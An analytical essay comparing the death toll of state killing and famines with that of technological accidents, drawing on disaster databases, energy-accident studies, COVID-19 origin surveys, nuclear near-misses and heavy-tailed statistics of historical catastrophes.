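EM-DAT, an international database of disasters, is the nearest equivalent for accidents to these lists of mass killings. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED), a Belgian university institute, has run it since 1988. It holds more than 26,000 events going back to 1900. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues (2025) class about a third of them as technological in *EM-DAT*.

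### What EM-DAT counts

EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* includes an event in the database if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to an emergency declaration or a call for international help. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* limits technological disasters to accidents and excludes war, violence and terrorism, so the database should not overlap much with counts of state killing. EM-DAT's *Complex and Technological Hazards* divides the accidents into industrial, transport and miscellaneous groups, with house fires in the miscellaneous group.

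*Geospatial and Temporal Patterns of Natural and Man-made (Technological) Disasters (1900-2024)* (2024) lists deaths from technological accidents by decade, which total about 395,000. That is roughly one death for every 250 of the estimated 100 million people killed in mass atrocities.

About two-thirds of the 395,000 died in transport accidents: 111,000 on ships and boats, 69,000 on roads, 51,000 in aircraft and 29,000 on trains. Industrial explosions killed about 37,000. The figure for ships and boats is the study's count of "water-related" deaths. EM-DAT's water category covers ships and ferries, and the technological total only adds up if those deaths are included, although the study attributes them to floods and water scarcity.

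The total is certainly too low. EM-DAT lists 22 technological disasters for 1900 to 1910 and 3,187 for 2001 to 2010, and much of that increase must come from better reporting. Before the 1990s, its staff relied on a few printed sources. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* recommends leaving out data from before 2000 when studying trends, and warns that the database often misses indirect deaths, such as those from disease after a flood.

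EM-DAT also seems to leave the deadliest dam failure in history out of its accident figures. The Banqiao dam in China burst in 1975 and killed at least 26,000 people, but EM-DAT records only 6,779 deaths from technological disasters for 1971 to 1975. *Characteristics of Technological Disasters* (Altintas, Ataman and Ongar, 2024) gives dam collapses as an example of a miscellaneous accident, but a typhoon caused the Banqiao collapse, so EM-DAT may list the deaths under storms or floods. It counts epidemics as natural disasters too, so its accident total would exclude a pandemic that began in a laboratory.

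Some of the deaths in EM-DAT have little to do with faulty machines. Its miscellaneous accidents include the 2015 crush at Mina, near Mecca, which killed about 2,000 pilgrims, and its transport accidents include the sinking of migrants' boats in the Mediterranean.

### Two lists of energy accidents

The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, began a database of energy accidents in the 1990s because general disaster lists covered them poorly. It covers accidents since 1970 and follows each fuel from the mine or well to waste disposal. This matters because most accidents with coal, oil and gas happen before the fuel reaches a power plant. An accident counts as severe if it meets any one of seven criteria, such as 5 deaths or 10 injuries (Spada and Burgherr, 2023, *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition*).

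*Final Report on Severe Accident Risks including Key Indicators* (Burgherr, Eckle and Hirschberg, 2011) uses the database to count deaths between 1970 and 2008, mostly from accidents that killed at least five people immediately. Its figures add up to about 94,000 deaths worldwide, around nine-tenths of them outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Banqiao and the nearby Shimantan dam account for 26,000 of the deaths. Chinese coal mines account for almost as many, and the true number is probably much higher. Burgherr and colleagues consider the Chinese data representative only for 1994 to 1999, because deaths in earlier years were heavily underreported. The database records about 1,900 deaths a year for that period and an average of about 440 a year for the other 33 years. If miners died at the higher rate throughout, the database is missing about 48,000 deaths.

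Benjamin Sovacool, who studies energy policy, compiled a different list. *The costs of failure* (Sovacool 2008) lists 279 energy accidents between 1907 and 2007 that caused 182,156 deaths, almost twice the Paul Scherrer total from far fewer accidents. The list grew to almost 1,100 accidents and more than 210,000 deaths in *Profiling technological failure and disaster in the energy sector* (Sovacool, Kryman and Laine 2015), and to 4,450 accidents and more than 278,000 deaths, going back to 1800, in *Critically assessing and projecting the frequency, severity, and cost of major energy accidents* (Kim, Ryu and Sovacool 2021).

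The first 279 accidents average about 650 deaths each, the 820 or so added in the first expansion about 34, and the next 3,350 about 20. One or a few enormous disasters must therefore make up most of the original total. Kim and colleagues attribute 67 percent of deaths, about 186,000, to hydroelectric dams, while the Paul Scherrer figure for dams is about 30,000. The two lists cover different years, but most of the gap almost certainly comes from how they count deaths from the Banqiao dam failure.

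Kim and colleagues also project between 986,000 and 1.72 million potential deaths from energy accidents in 2040, three to six times their total for the previous two centuries. This forecast is hard to believe, and may partly reflect how much weight a single dam has in the data.

### Banqiao, Bhopal and Chernobyl

The low estimate for Banqiao, 26,000, covers people who drowned. A widely cited estimate of 171,000 adds about 145,000 people who died from hunger and disease after the flood, and some estimates reach 230,000. The Chinese government kept the disaster largely secret for years, so these later deaths are hard to check. But 171,000 is the fairer figure to compare with Rummel's totals, which also include deaths from hunger and disease.

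In December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and a cloud of poisonous gas drifted over the crowded districts nearby. The first official death toll was about 2,300, and the state government later confirmed almost 3,800. Estimates that include later deaths from damaged lungs and other lasting injuries range from about 15,000 to 25,000. EM-DAT must be using one of the lowest figures, because it records 2,906 deaths from all gas leaks since 1900.

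Bhopal's immediate toll is uncertain because families and officials buried or cremated many bodies quickly, without a full record. The later toll is also uncertain, because a survivor who dies of lung disease ten years afterwards might have developed it anyway, and someone has to decide which deaths to attribute to the gas.

Of the three accidents, Chernobyl has the widest gap between death estimates relative to its size. Burgherr and colleagues count 31 immediate deaths from the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine. In 2005, the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Estimates that cover a much larger population go up to 60,000, and a few critics of nuclear power give far higher numbers.

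Nobody can identify most of these victims, because the extra cancers are too few to stand out from the normal rate. Researchers estimate the number of deaths, usually by assuming that the risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is safe. Suppose 500 million people each receive an extra millisievert of radiation, and each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer. Each person's risk then rises by 1 in 20,000, which gives 25,000 deaths. If very small doses are harmless, the correct number could be close to zero.

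Deaths from later disease can also make up nearly all of a forecast death toll. Burgherr and colleagues used a standard computer model to simulate the worst of six possible releases from a modern reactor at an American site. They estimated about 140 early deaths and 19,400 later deaths from cancer.

The high estimates of 230,000 deaths for Banqiao, 25,000 for Bhopal and 60,000 for Chernobyl total 315,000, or about 0.3 percent of 100 million. Even with these estimates, the claim that governments have killed far more people than technology is very secure for single large disasters.

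### Accidents that kill a few people at a time

EM-DAT includes a bus crash that kills ten people but would normally leave out a car crash that kills two. CRED's *Technological Disasters* (2022) lists about 43,600 road deaths in the database between 2000 and 2021. It also cites a World Health Organization figure of 1.35 million road deaths in 2016, a rate that would reach 43,600 in about 12 days.

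The WHO's estimate for 2021 is a little lower, at about 1.19 million. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that accidents at work kill about 330,000 people a year and work-related diseases kill another 2.6 million. The deaths from disease belong on a separate line, for the same reason as the later deaths from Chernobyl.

| Cause | Deaths in a year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All unintentional injuries (WHO) | About 3.2 million | 2019 |
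| Road crashes (WHO) | About 1.19 million | 2021 |
| Accidents at work (ILO) | About 330,000 | 2019 |
| Technological disasters (CRED) | About 7,500 | Average for 2000–21 |
| Civilians killed by explosive weapons, whoever used them | At least 22,600 | 2025 |
| Civilians killed by governments in one-sided violence | Almost 5,900 | 2025 |

The first three rows overlap, because unintentional injuries include road crashes and most accidents at work, and some people die in crashes while working.

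The two figures for state killing would add up to about 28,500 if governments were responsible for every civilian death from explosive weapons in 2025 and none of those deaths also counted as one-sided violence. Road crashes kill about 40 times as many people. The figures for state killing leave out many victims, but even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be far below the number of road deaths.

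One recent year could be unusually mild, but 100 million state killings since 1900 average about 800,000 a year, which is also below the current number of road deaths. Unintentional injuries of all kinds now kill more people each year than governments did on average, even by Rummel's highest estimate of 2.6 million a year. The world population was much smaller then, though, so each person's risk from state killing was higher than this comparison suggests.

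Someone defending the argument from history could object that many of these deaths are not technological accidents. That is a good objection to using the figure for all unintentional injuries, which includes people who fall at home or drown while swimming, but it is weaker for road crashes. The car often works properly and the driver makes the mistake, but the same is true of many bus crashes and shipwrecks in EM-DAT, and the number of people who die in a crash doesn't affect whether it was an accident.

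The original comparison also sets no minimum toll for democide, whereas EM-DAT leaves out most accidents that kill only a few people. With no threshold on either side, it is far from obvious that governments have killed more people than accidents involving technology, and in recent years they have clearly killed fewer. The argument from history therefore has to be about catastrophes. It is still worth making, because a million separate crashes do not threaten a country's survival the way one event killing a million people might.

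### Why large accidents have stayed limited

One explanation is that people learn from accidents before much worse ones happen. Investigators find the cause, engineers change the design, and governments pass new rules. *Major industrial accidents since the beginning of the 20th century*, by Ineris, the French institute for industrial risks, describes prevention policy as largely a response to past disasters. After a chemical plant released dioxin over the Italian town of Seveso in 1976, the European Community adopted the Seveso Directive on industrial hazards. A later version also required companies to report accidents, which gave analysts data on how often they happened.

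The record gives this explanation some support. CRED found that between 2000 and 2021 the number of technological disasters fell by about 12 a year, and deaths from them by about 357 a year. EM-DAT lists 300 air disasters for the 1990s and 158 for the 2010s, even though airlines carried far more passengers in the later decade. The low share of energy deaths in OECD countries also fits, since these countries tend to have stricter safety rules. But they also differ from other countries in many other ways.

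Learning from failures depends on people surviving them and being willing to discuss them. Secrecy about Banqiao must have made it harder for engineers elsewhere to learn from the disaster.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity here means that parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to stop a failure from spreading.

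Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water pumps stopped, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A control room light suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, which made the overheating worse. Each failure was fairly ordinary, but the combination was very hard to understand at the time. Perrow thought that adding more safety devices could make this problem worse, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

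Perrow's theory is consistent with few accidents being enormous, because a catastrophe also requires many people nearby and a way for the harm to reach them. At Bhopal, the gas escaped at night, when people living near the plant were asleep and had little warning. Many other failures at chemical plants have killed nobody outside the site. On this view, large accidents have been rare partly through luck and partly because most systems cannot hurt many people at once.

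Sovacool blamed energy accidents on complexity, tight coupling, speed and human error, which is close to Perrow's explanation. But the dam failure that probably dominates Sovacool's total is a poor example of Perrow's theory. Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but not complex, since dam failures are easy to understand. He also blamed Bhopal and Chernobyl largely on bad management. So none of these three disasters is good evidence that complexity makes catastrophe unavoidable.

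Aviation is also a problem for Perrow's theory, because it is complex and tightly coupled but has still become much safer. Researchers at Berkeley who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control argued that constant training and a habit of reporting mistakes can keep such systems reliable. Perrow's supporters answer that rare accidents are still accidents, and that a good record over a few decades may not last. The dispute is hard to settle because the two sides have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling.

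The two accounts predict different things about a new technology. If feedback keeps accidents small, the danger per hour of use should be highest in the early years and fall as people gain experience. A technology whose first serious failure was huge would be the main danger, because people would have had no smaller failures to learn from. If Perrow is right, experience removes familiar failures but not unexpected combinations of failures. Accidents would increase as people built more of these systems and connected them more closely, and the worst toll would depend on how many people a single system could reach.

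Burgherr and colleagues compare safety studies of Britain's gas-cooled reactors with the reactors' accident record. The studies put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, or 0.15 expected cases over 1,500 reactor-years. In less operating time than that, the reactors had three accidents with fairly large releases of radiation, two at Windscale in England and one at Trawsfynydd in Wales. A release is not exactly the same as core damage, but Burgherr and colleagues still judged the studies optimistic. Developers of a new technology have even less operating history to check their calculations against.

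## Deaths that could be counted on either side

The comparison between state killing and accidents depends heavily on how three events are classified. China's famine under Mao killed about 30 million people, the Soviet famine of 1932–33 about 6 million, and the COVID-19 pandemic about 22 million. The famines count as state killing only if the leaders meant people to die or knowingly let them, and the pandemic counts as an accident only if the virus came from research. Experts still disagree on these questions.

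### China's Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union. Party officials forced peasants into communes and moved many of them from the fields to steelmaking and construction. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took its share of grain based on those reports. The Association for Asian Studies estimates that 30 million people starved to death, roughly one in twenty Chinese.

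Most other estimates are between 18 million and 45 million. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* says two are widely regarded as the most credible: 35 million from the journalist Yang Jisheng and 45 million from the historian Frank Dikötter. It is easy to overcount deaths by including lost births. The Cato Institute's *There’s a mystery in China that’s decades old* calculates that China had about 52 million fewer people by 1962 than it would have had if earlier growth had continued, but many of those missing people were never born.

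Some of Mao's defenders reject all these figures. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Advancing a milder version of Mao's calamities* quotes the mathematician Sun Jingxian, who claims that hunger killed at most 2.5 million people and that higher estimates are based on flawed statistics. His claim is hard to accept because China's official death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand people in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960. Deaths above the 1957 rate total about 15 million from 1958 to 1961, and officials probably missed many more.

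Almost two-thirds of those 15 million deaths were in 1960, and Mao had received several warnings by then. In April 1959, he circulated a report that about 25 million people in 15 provinces had too little food. That summer, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a party meeting. Mao dismissed him, and the purge that followed made other officials afraid to report hunger. China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959. Fourie, in *What was the Great Leap Forward?*, attributes the continued exports to Mao's wish to save face.

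Dikötter comes closest to calling the famine murder. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), he quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut, another historian, replied that Mao was using a figure of speech about cutting the number of industrial projects. If Garnaut is right, the most famous evidence for murder is not about the famine. But Dikötter also estimates that officials and militias beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death, including people they accused of hoarding grain, and those deaths were killings whatever Mao intended for everyone else.

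The economist Amartya Sen emphasised error, arguing that without a free press, officials' reports misled the Chinese government, which in 1960 believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that the countryside had enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, yet death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They attributed this to planners setting grain quotas in advance and taking a larger share from productive regions, which therefore lost the most when harvests fell short. This could happen without anyone intending people to starve.

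Rigid quotas explain how the famine began better than they explain why it lasted. China's leaders could have cut the quotas once they knew people were dying, but they did not change course until late 1960, after investigators found mass death in Xinyang, a prefecture where perhaps a million people had died. Mao may not have known the scale before then, since officials in Xinyang had intercepted letters asking for help, but he had punished people who tried to warn him. It seems fair to attribute many of the early deaths to error and most deaths from late 1959 onwards to recklessness. Rummel's definition of democide would include the deaths caused by recklessness.

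### The Soviet famine of 1932–33

Stalin's government forced peasants onto collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. Most estimates of the resulting deaths are between 5.5 million and 8.7 million. Almost 4 million people died in Ukraine and about 1.5 million in Kazakhstan, where officials seized herders' livestock.

The evidence that the leaders knew people were starving is stronger here. In January 1933, Stalin ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the nearby Kuban region in search of food. Within about two months, the police had caught roughly 220,000 people and sent most of them home. The government also exported 1.8 million tonnes of grain during the famine, enough to feed more than 5 million people for a year, according to the economist Michael Ellman.

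Robert Conquest argued in *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) that Stalin deliberately inflicted the famine on Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who studied the Soviet archives for *The Years of Hunger* (2004), found no such plan. In their account, Stalin's policies caused the crisis, and his government then cut grain quotas several times and sent some food back to Ukraine, though far too little. Conquest later told them that he did not think Stalin had set out to cause a famine, but that Stalin could have prevented it and had put other Soviet interests first.

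Conquest and his critics ended up fairly close on the facts. Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, pointed out that whether the famine deaths count as intentional killing depends partly on what intent means. Exporting grain in order to starve peasants is clearly intentional killing, but exporting it to buy machinery while knowing that peasants will starve is harder to classify.

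*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932–33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) added statistical evidence of discrimination. The state took more grain from regions with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians, and more people died in those regions, even outside Ukraine. Differences in how much food the regions could produce did not explain the deaths. Incompetence alone is unlikely to have produced this pattern, but Stalin's distrust of Ukrainian peasants could have, even without a plan to kill them.

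The same standard should apply to famines and accidents. If recklessness makes a famine a killing, it might also make some of the worst technological accidents killings. At the Banqiao dam, for example, officials overruled Chen Xing, a Chinese hydrologist who had warned that the dam needed more sluice gates.

### The 1977 influenza

In May 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-eastern China and soon spread around the world. H1N1 had disappeared from humans in 1957. Influenza viruses normally mutate quickly, but *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that the 1977 strain was almost identical to viruses from 1950. The most likely explanation is that scientists had kept the virus in storage and it escaped from a laboratory or a live-vaccine trial.

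*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats an accidental release of the influenza virus as an established fact. Many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of strains used in live-vaccine research. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* says nobody has confirmed the theory that the virus escaped, but it explains why the main natural alternative, a dormant virus becoming active again, does not fit the biology of influenza. Some kind of research origin therefore seems very likely, though nobody has identified the laboratory or the trial.

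The death toll is much less certain. A common estimate is 700,000, almost twice the number of deaths from all technological disasters in EM-DAT. But the new virus mostly caused mild illness in people under about 25, while the excess deaths were mainly among older people. H3N2, another influenza virus circulating at the same time, may have killed many of them.

### COVID-19

WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. The excess includes people who died because health care broke down, as well as those killed by the virus. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* attributes 18.0 million deaths to COVID-19 over the same four years. If the virus came from research, the pandemic would be by far the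 deadliest technological accident in history on either estimate.

Official bodies disagree about the origin of SARS-CoV-2. WHO (2025) reports that an advisory group of 27 experts concluded in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence favoured spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information about safety at the city's laboratories. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the origin but had not received them.

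The CIA announced in January 2025 that it considered a research origin for COVID-19 more likely than a natural one, but Fortune (2025) notes that the agency had low confidence in this judgement and still thought both origins plausible. In June 2026, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released files under the heading *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The evidence is much weaker than this heading suggests. One of the files, a 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that conditions in Wuhan made an accidental release possible, but it gave equal weight to a natural origin. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files* describes American agencies as still divided.

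Virologists who study how pandemics begin are much less divided and mostly favour an animal origin, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). The earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Michael Worobey, one of the scientists who mapped the cases, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a cluster would arise by coincidence after a laboratory leak. But that estimate is only as reliable as the list of early cases, and nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

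Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 168 experts, mainly virologists and epidemiologists, how likely different origins of the pandemic were. On average, they gave a natural origin 77 percent and a research accident 21 percent. The median for a natural origin was 90 percent, so a sceptical minority pulled the average down. Only 15 percent of those invited completed the survey, which excluded experts in countries that Freedom House rates "not free", including China.

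*Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Good Judgment, 2024) surveyed 54 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. Together they put the probability of a natural origin at 74 percent, a research accident at 25 percent, and anything else, including deliberate release, at 1 percent. Ten of them thought an accident was the most likely cause. The forecasters disagreed mostly about whether Chinese officials had behaved like people hiding a laboratory accident or like any authoritarian government in a crisis.

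The two surveys are not completely independent, because John Halstead commissioned the forecasts and co-wrote the survey of experts. Both came before the official assessments of 2025 and 2026, although none of those settled the matter. A probability of 20 to 25 percent for a research accident is reasonable, but it could change a lot if China released the missing records.

If there is a 21 percent chance that COVID-19 began with an accident, the expected number of accidental deaths from it is about 4.6 million (0.21 × 22.1 million). That is more than eleven times the EM-DAT total for all technological disasters. The true number is either zero or about 22 million, so the average matches neither, but leaving COVID-19 out amounts to assuming that the chance of an accident is zero.

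### Accidents with weapons

Some accidents happen inside systems that governments built to kill. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded onto computers at the North American air defence command made it look as if the Soviet Union was launching a massive attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no missiles.

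Bombs have also come close to exploding by accident. In January 1961, an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from detonating.

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) counts 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone nearly used nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how close any of them came to war. People caught the errors in time, which could mean that the safeguards worked. But in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used Perrow's theory of accidents to argue that luck had played a large part and that the military was poor at learning from its mistakes.

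Almost nobody died in these incidents, so they barely affect the death toll on either side. If the Soviet Union had fired at American cities after the 1983 false alarm, the deaths would probably have counted as state killing, as Hiroshima does in Rummel's data. But the cause would have been a technical fault that better satellites might have prevented.

Some smaller cases are also hard to classify as either state killings or accidents. In 1988, the crew of an American warship deliberately shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for a fighter jet, killing 290 people. In 1979, anthrax that the Soviet government had made as a weapon escaped by accident from a plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

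Accidental nuclear war could matter as much as the whole record of state killing, even if it is very unlikely. Suppose the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 each year, and it would kill 500 million people. The expected toll would be 500,000 deaths a year, compared with an average of about 800,000 a year from state killing since 1900. Nobody knows the real probability, and the absence of a nuclear war so far is compatible with a wide range of values.

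### How the ratio changes

The table below starts from 100 million deaths from state killing. That total may already include some famine deaths, because Anderton and Brauer merged datasets with different definitions. To cover both possibilities, the table adds 36 million when the two famines count as state killing and subtracts 36 million when they do not.

The accident count starts at 700,000 deaths, which is the EM-DAT total plus the high estimates for Banqiao, Bhopal and Chernobyl. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, its deaths add 22.1 million. The last row adds about 55 million road deaths, a rough figure that combines a common estimate of 25 million by the late 1990s with about 30 million since then.

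| Coding | State killing | Accidental deaths | State deaths per accidental death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famines in, COVID-19 natural | 136 million | 0.7 million | About 190 |
| Famines out, COVID-19 natural | 64 million | 0.7 million | About 90 |
| Famines in, COVID-19 a laboratory accident | 136 million | 22.8 million | About 6 |
| Famines out, COVID-19 a laboratory accident | 64 million | 22.8 million | About 2.8 |
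| Any of these, with road deaths added | 64–136 million | 56–78 million | About 0.8 to 2.4 |

Counting 700,000 deaths from the 1977 influenza as accidental would halve the ratio if COVID-19 had a natural origin, and would barely change it otherwise.

Governments have killed more people than large accidents have under all four ways of classifying the famines and COVID-19. This holds even if the starting total for state killing is 85 million, the bottom of the plausible range, although the lowest of the four ratios then falls to about 2. The size of the ratio is much less certain, because it changes by a factor of more than 30 depending on the origin of COVID-19 and by a factor of about two depending on how both famines are classified.

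State killing's lead over accidents almost disappears if we count the famines as accidental failures of central planning and COVID-19 as a laboratory accident. The totals would then be 64 million deaths from state killing and 59 million from accidents. Adding road deaths would put accidents well ahead.

It is fairly safe to say that states have killed more people than large technological accidents have, as long as policy failures do not count as accidents. But we cannot safely say that they have killed a hundred times more, because that assumes COVID-19 had a natural origin. Someone who thinks a natural origin is 75 to 80 percent likely should still see a 20 to 25 percent chance that a single research accident killed more than 20 million people.

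## Rankings of catastrophes and the statistics of extreme events

Totals in the history of mass death often depend on one or two events, as the accident total does on COVID-19. This makes it hard to tell what the past implies about the next 25 or 100 years.

### The 85 largest losses of life

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, ranked catastrophes of all kinds in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. He used a script to collect events from Wikipedia and kept those that killed at least 0.1 percent of the people alive when they began. That left 85 events: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters.

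Seventeen of these killed at least 1 percent of humanity in less than a decade. Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same essay, lists them all. Eleven have happened since 1500:

| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1939–45 | 70 million | 3.1% |
| Spanish flu | 1918–20 | 41 million | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–48 | 9 million | 1.7% |
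| Deccan famine, India | 1630–32 | 7 million | 1.4% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–11 | 22 million | 1.3% |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–20 | 6 million | 1.3% |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–73 | 10 million | 1.2% |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–79 | 17 million | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–84 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–93 | 11 million | 1.2% |
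| First World War | 1914–18 | 20 million | 1.1% |

Six of the eleven are famines, three are epidemics and two are wars. Only two of the full seventeen killed more than 10 percent of humanity, and both were plagues before 1500. The Black Death killed about 27 percent and the Plague of Justinian, in the sixth century, about 15 percent.

Technological disasters were too small for the list. Even the highest estimate for the Banqiao dam failure, 230,000 deaths, is about 0.006 percent of the world's population in 1975. The death toll would have to be almost 18 times larger to join the 85 events on the list. COVID-19 may be an exception. Its 22 million excess deaths are almost 0.3 percent of humanity, so it would be a technological accident large enough for the list if the virus came from research.

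The ranking is less helpful on state killing. Steinhardt left out genocides because many of them happened during wars, and the war totals already include the victims. The 70 million deaths in the Second World War combine soldiers, bombed civilians and victims of the Holocaust. Killings by governments in peacetime are missing unless they were counted under famine or forced labour. The categories also group deaths by how people died rather than by who was responsible, although Steinhardt notes that bad government policy contributed to many of the famines.

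The ranking also depends on its cut-offs. China's famine under Mao is missing from the eleven, but 30 million deaths would have been almost exactly 1 percent of the 3 billion people then alive. Dikötter's estimate of 45 million would put it in fourth place. The ten-year limit excludes the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that killed more than 20 million people between 1850 and 1864.

### Deaths by type of regime

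*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* ranks only deliberate violence. It lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million, an average of 18 million each, while the other 106 killed an average of about 800,000. The First World War is one of the ten, so the list includes soldiers as well as civilians, and its total is not comparable with the 100 million people killed in mass atrocities since 1900.

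The essay attributes 153 million deaths (60 percent) to totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost all of private life, as Stalin's did. It attributes another 76 million (30 percent) to other authoritarian regimes and less than 3 percent to democracies. Killers outside government account for the remainder.

These percentages are shares of about 253 million deaths, not the full total of 266 million. As a share of the full total, 153 million would be only 57.5 percent. According to a footnote, the breakdown by regime covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which make up 95 percent of the full total. The breakdown by motive uses the same denominator. The essay attributes 174 million deaths (69 percent) to fanatics and 40 million (16 percent) to others, which leaves about 39 million in neither group.

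The shares depend on which famines are counted. The essay counts the Soviet famine in Ukraine as deliberate but leaves out Mao's famine and the famines in British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people. Adding the Indian famines would raise the democratic share from under 3 percent to around a tenth, if Victorian Britain counts as a democracy. Adding Mao's famine instead would raise the totalitarian share to about 65 percent. In either case, regimes without free elections would still be responsible for most of the killing.

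A share of deaths is also different from a level of risk. Totalitarian regimes have been rare, so their 60 percent share of the deaths implies that a year of totalitarian rule was far more dangerous than a year under an ordinary dictatorship. But most of those 153 million deaths come from Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China, and three governments are too small a sample to estimate reliably how many people the next totalitarian regime would kill.

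### How heavy tails work

Yearly road deaths are easy to forecast because no single crash can kill enough people to change the total much. War deaths are harder to forecast because one war can kill more people than all the others in a century combined.

A short formula captures Steinhardt's finding that, above 1 percent of humanity, frequency falls in proportion to severity. If *r* is the fraction of humanity killed, the exceedance rate is roughly

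0.0002 / *r* events per year.

With *r* = 0.1, this gives 0.002 events a year, the rate behind his forecast of a 5 percent chance over 25 years. Multiplying that rate by 25 gives the expected number of events, 0.05, which only approximates the probability of at least one. If the events happen independently and at a constant rate, that probability is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9 percent.

Under the formula, events that kill 1 to 10 percent of humanity and events that kill 10 to 100 percent each contribute the same expected loss, about 0.046 percent of humanity a year, or around 3.8 million deaths a year at today's population. The smaller events should happen 0.018 times a year and kill about 2.6 percent of humanity on average. The larger events should be ten times rarer, at 0.0018 a year, and ten times deadlier, killing about 26 percent on average.

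In general, the expected loss from events between sizes *a* and *b* is

∫ *r* × (0.0002 / *r*²) d*r* = 0.0002 × ln(*b*/*a*).

The result depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*, so each tenfold increase in severity adds the same amount. Half of the expected deaths from events that kill more than 1 percent of humanity would therefore come from events that kill more than 10 percent, and nobody has recorded one that large since the Black Death.

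The fit is rough. With only eleven events since 1500, the true rate could be anywhere from about one to four per century. Steinhardt also took the rate of 0.02 a year from the period since 1500, but the two plagues that make the tail look so heavy came earlier. The formula predicts about five events since 1500 that killed at least 2 percent of humanity, and there were two. It also predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1 percent, but the recorded frequency is 0.08, perhaps because historians have missed many of the smaller ones.

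A direct count gives a lower forecast. The earliest of the seventeen events began in 230 BC, and two of them have killed more than 10 percent of humanity in the roughly 2,250 years since then. At that rate, the chance of another in the next 25 years is about 2 percent. A base rate of 2 to 5 percent for all causes together seems defensible.

The formula cannot hold all the way up to extinction. With *r* = 1, it implies that something kills everyone about once every 5,000 years, which would mean about 40 extinctions in the more than 200,000 years that humans have existed. Either the curve bends downwards at some death toll above that of the Black Death, or the danger of extinction is mostly new.

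### Wars may have an even heavier tail

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Most were wars, but some were mass killings by dictators such as Stalin and Mao. They found that, above 25,000 deaths, a conflict ten times as large is about a fifth as frequent, compared with a tenth in Steinhardt's formula. At that rate, each tenfold step in severity adds about twice as many expected deaths as the step before.

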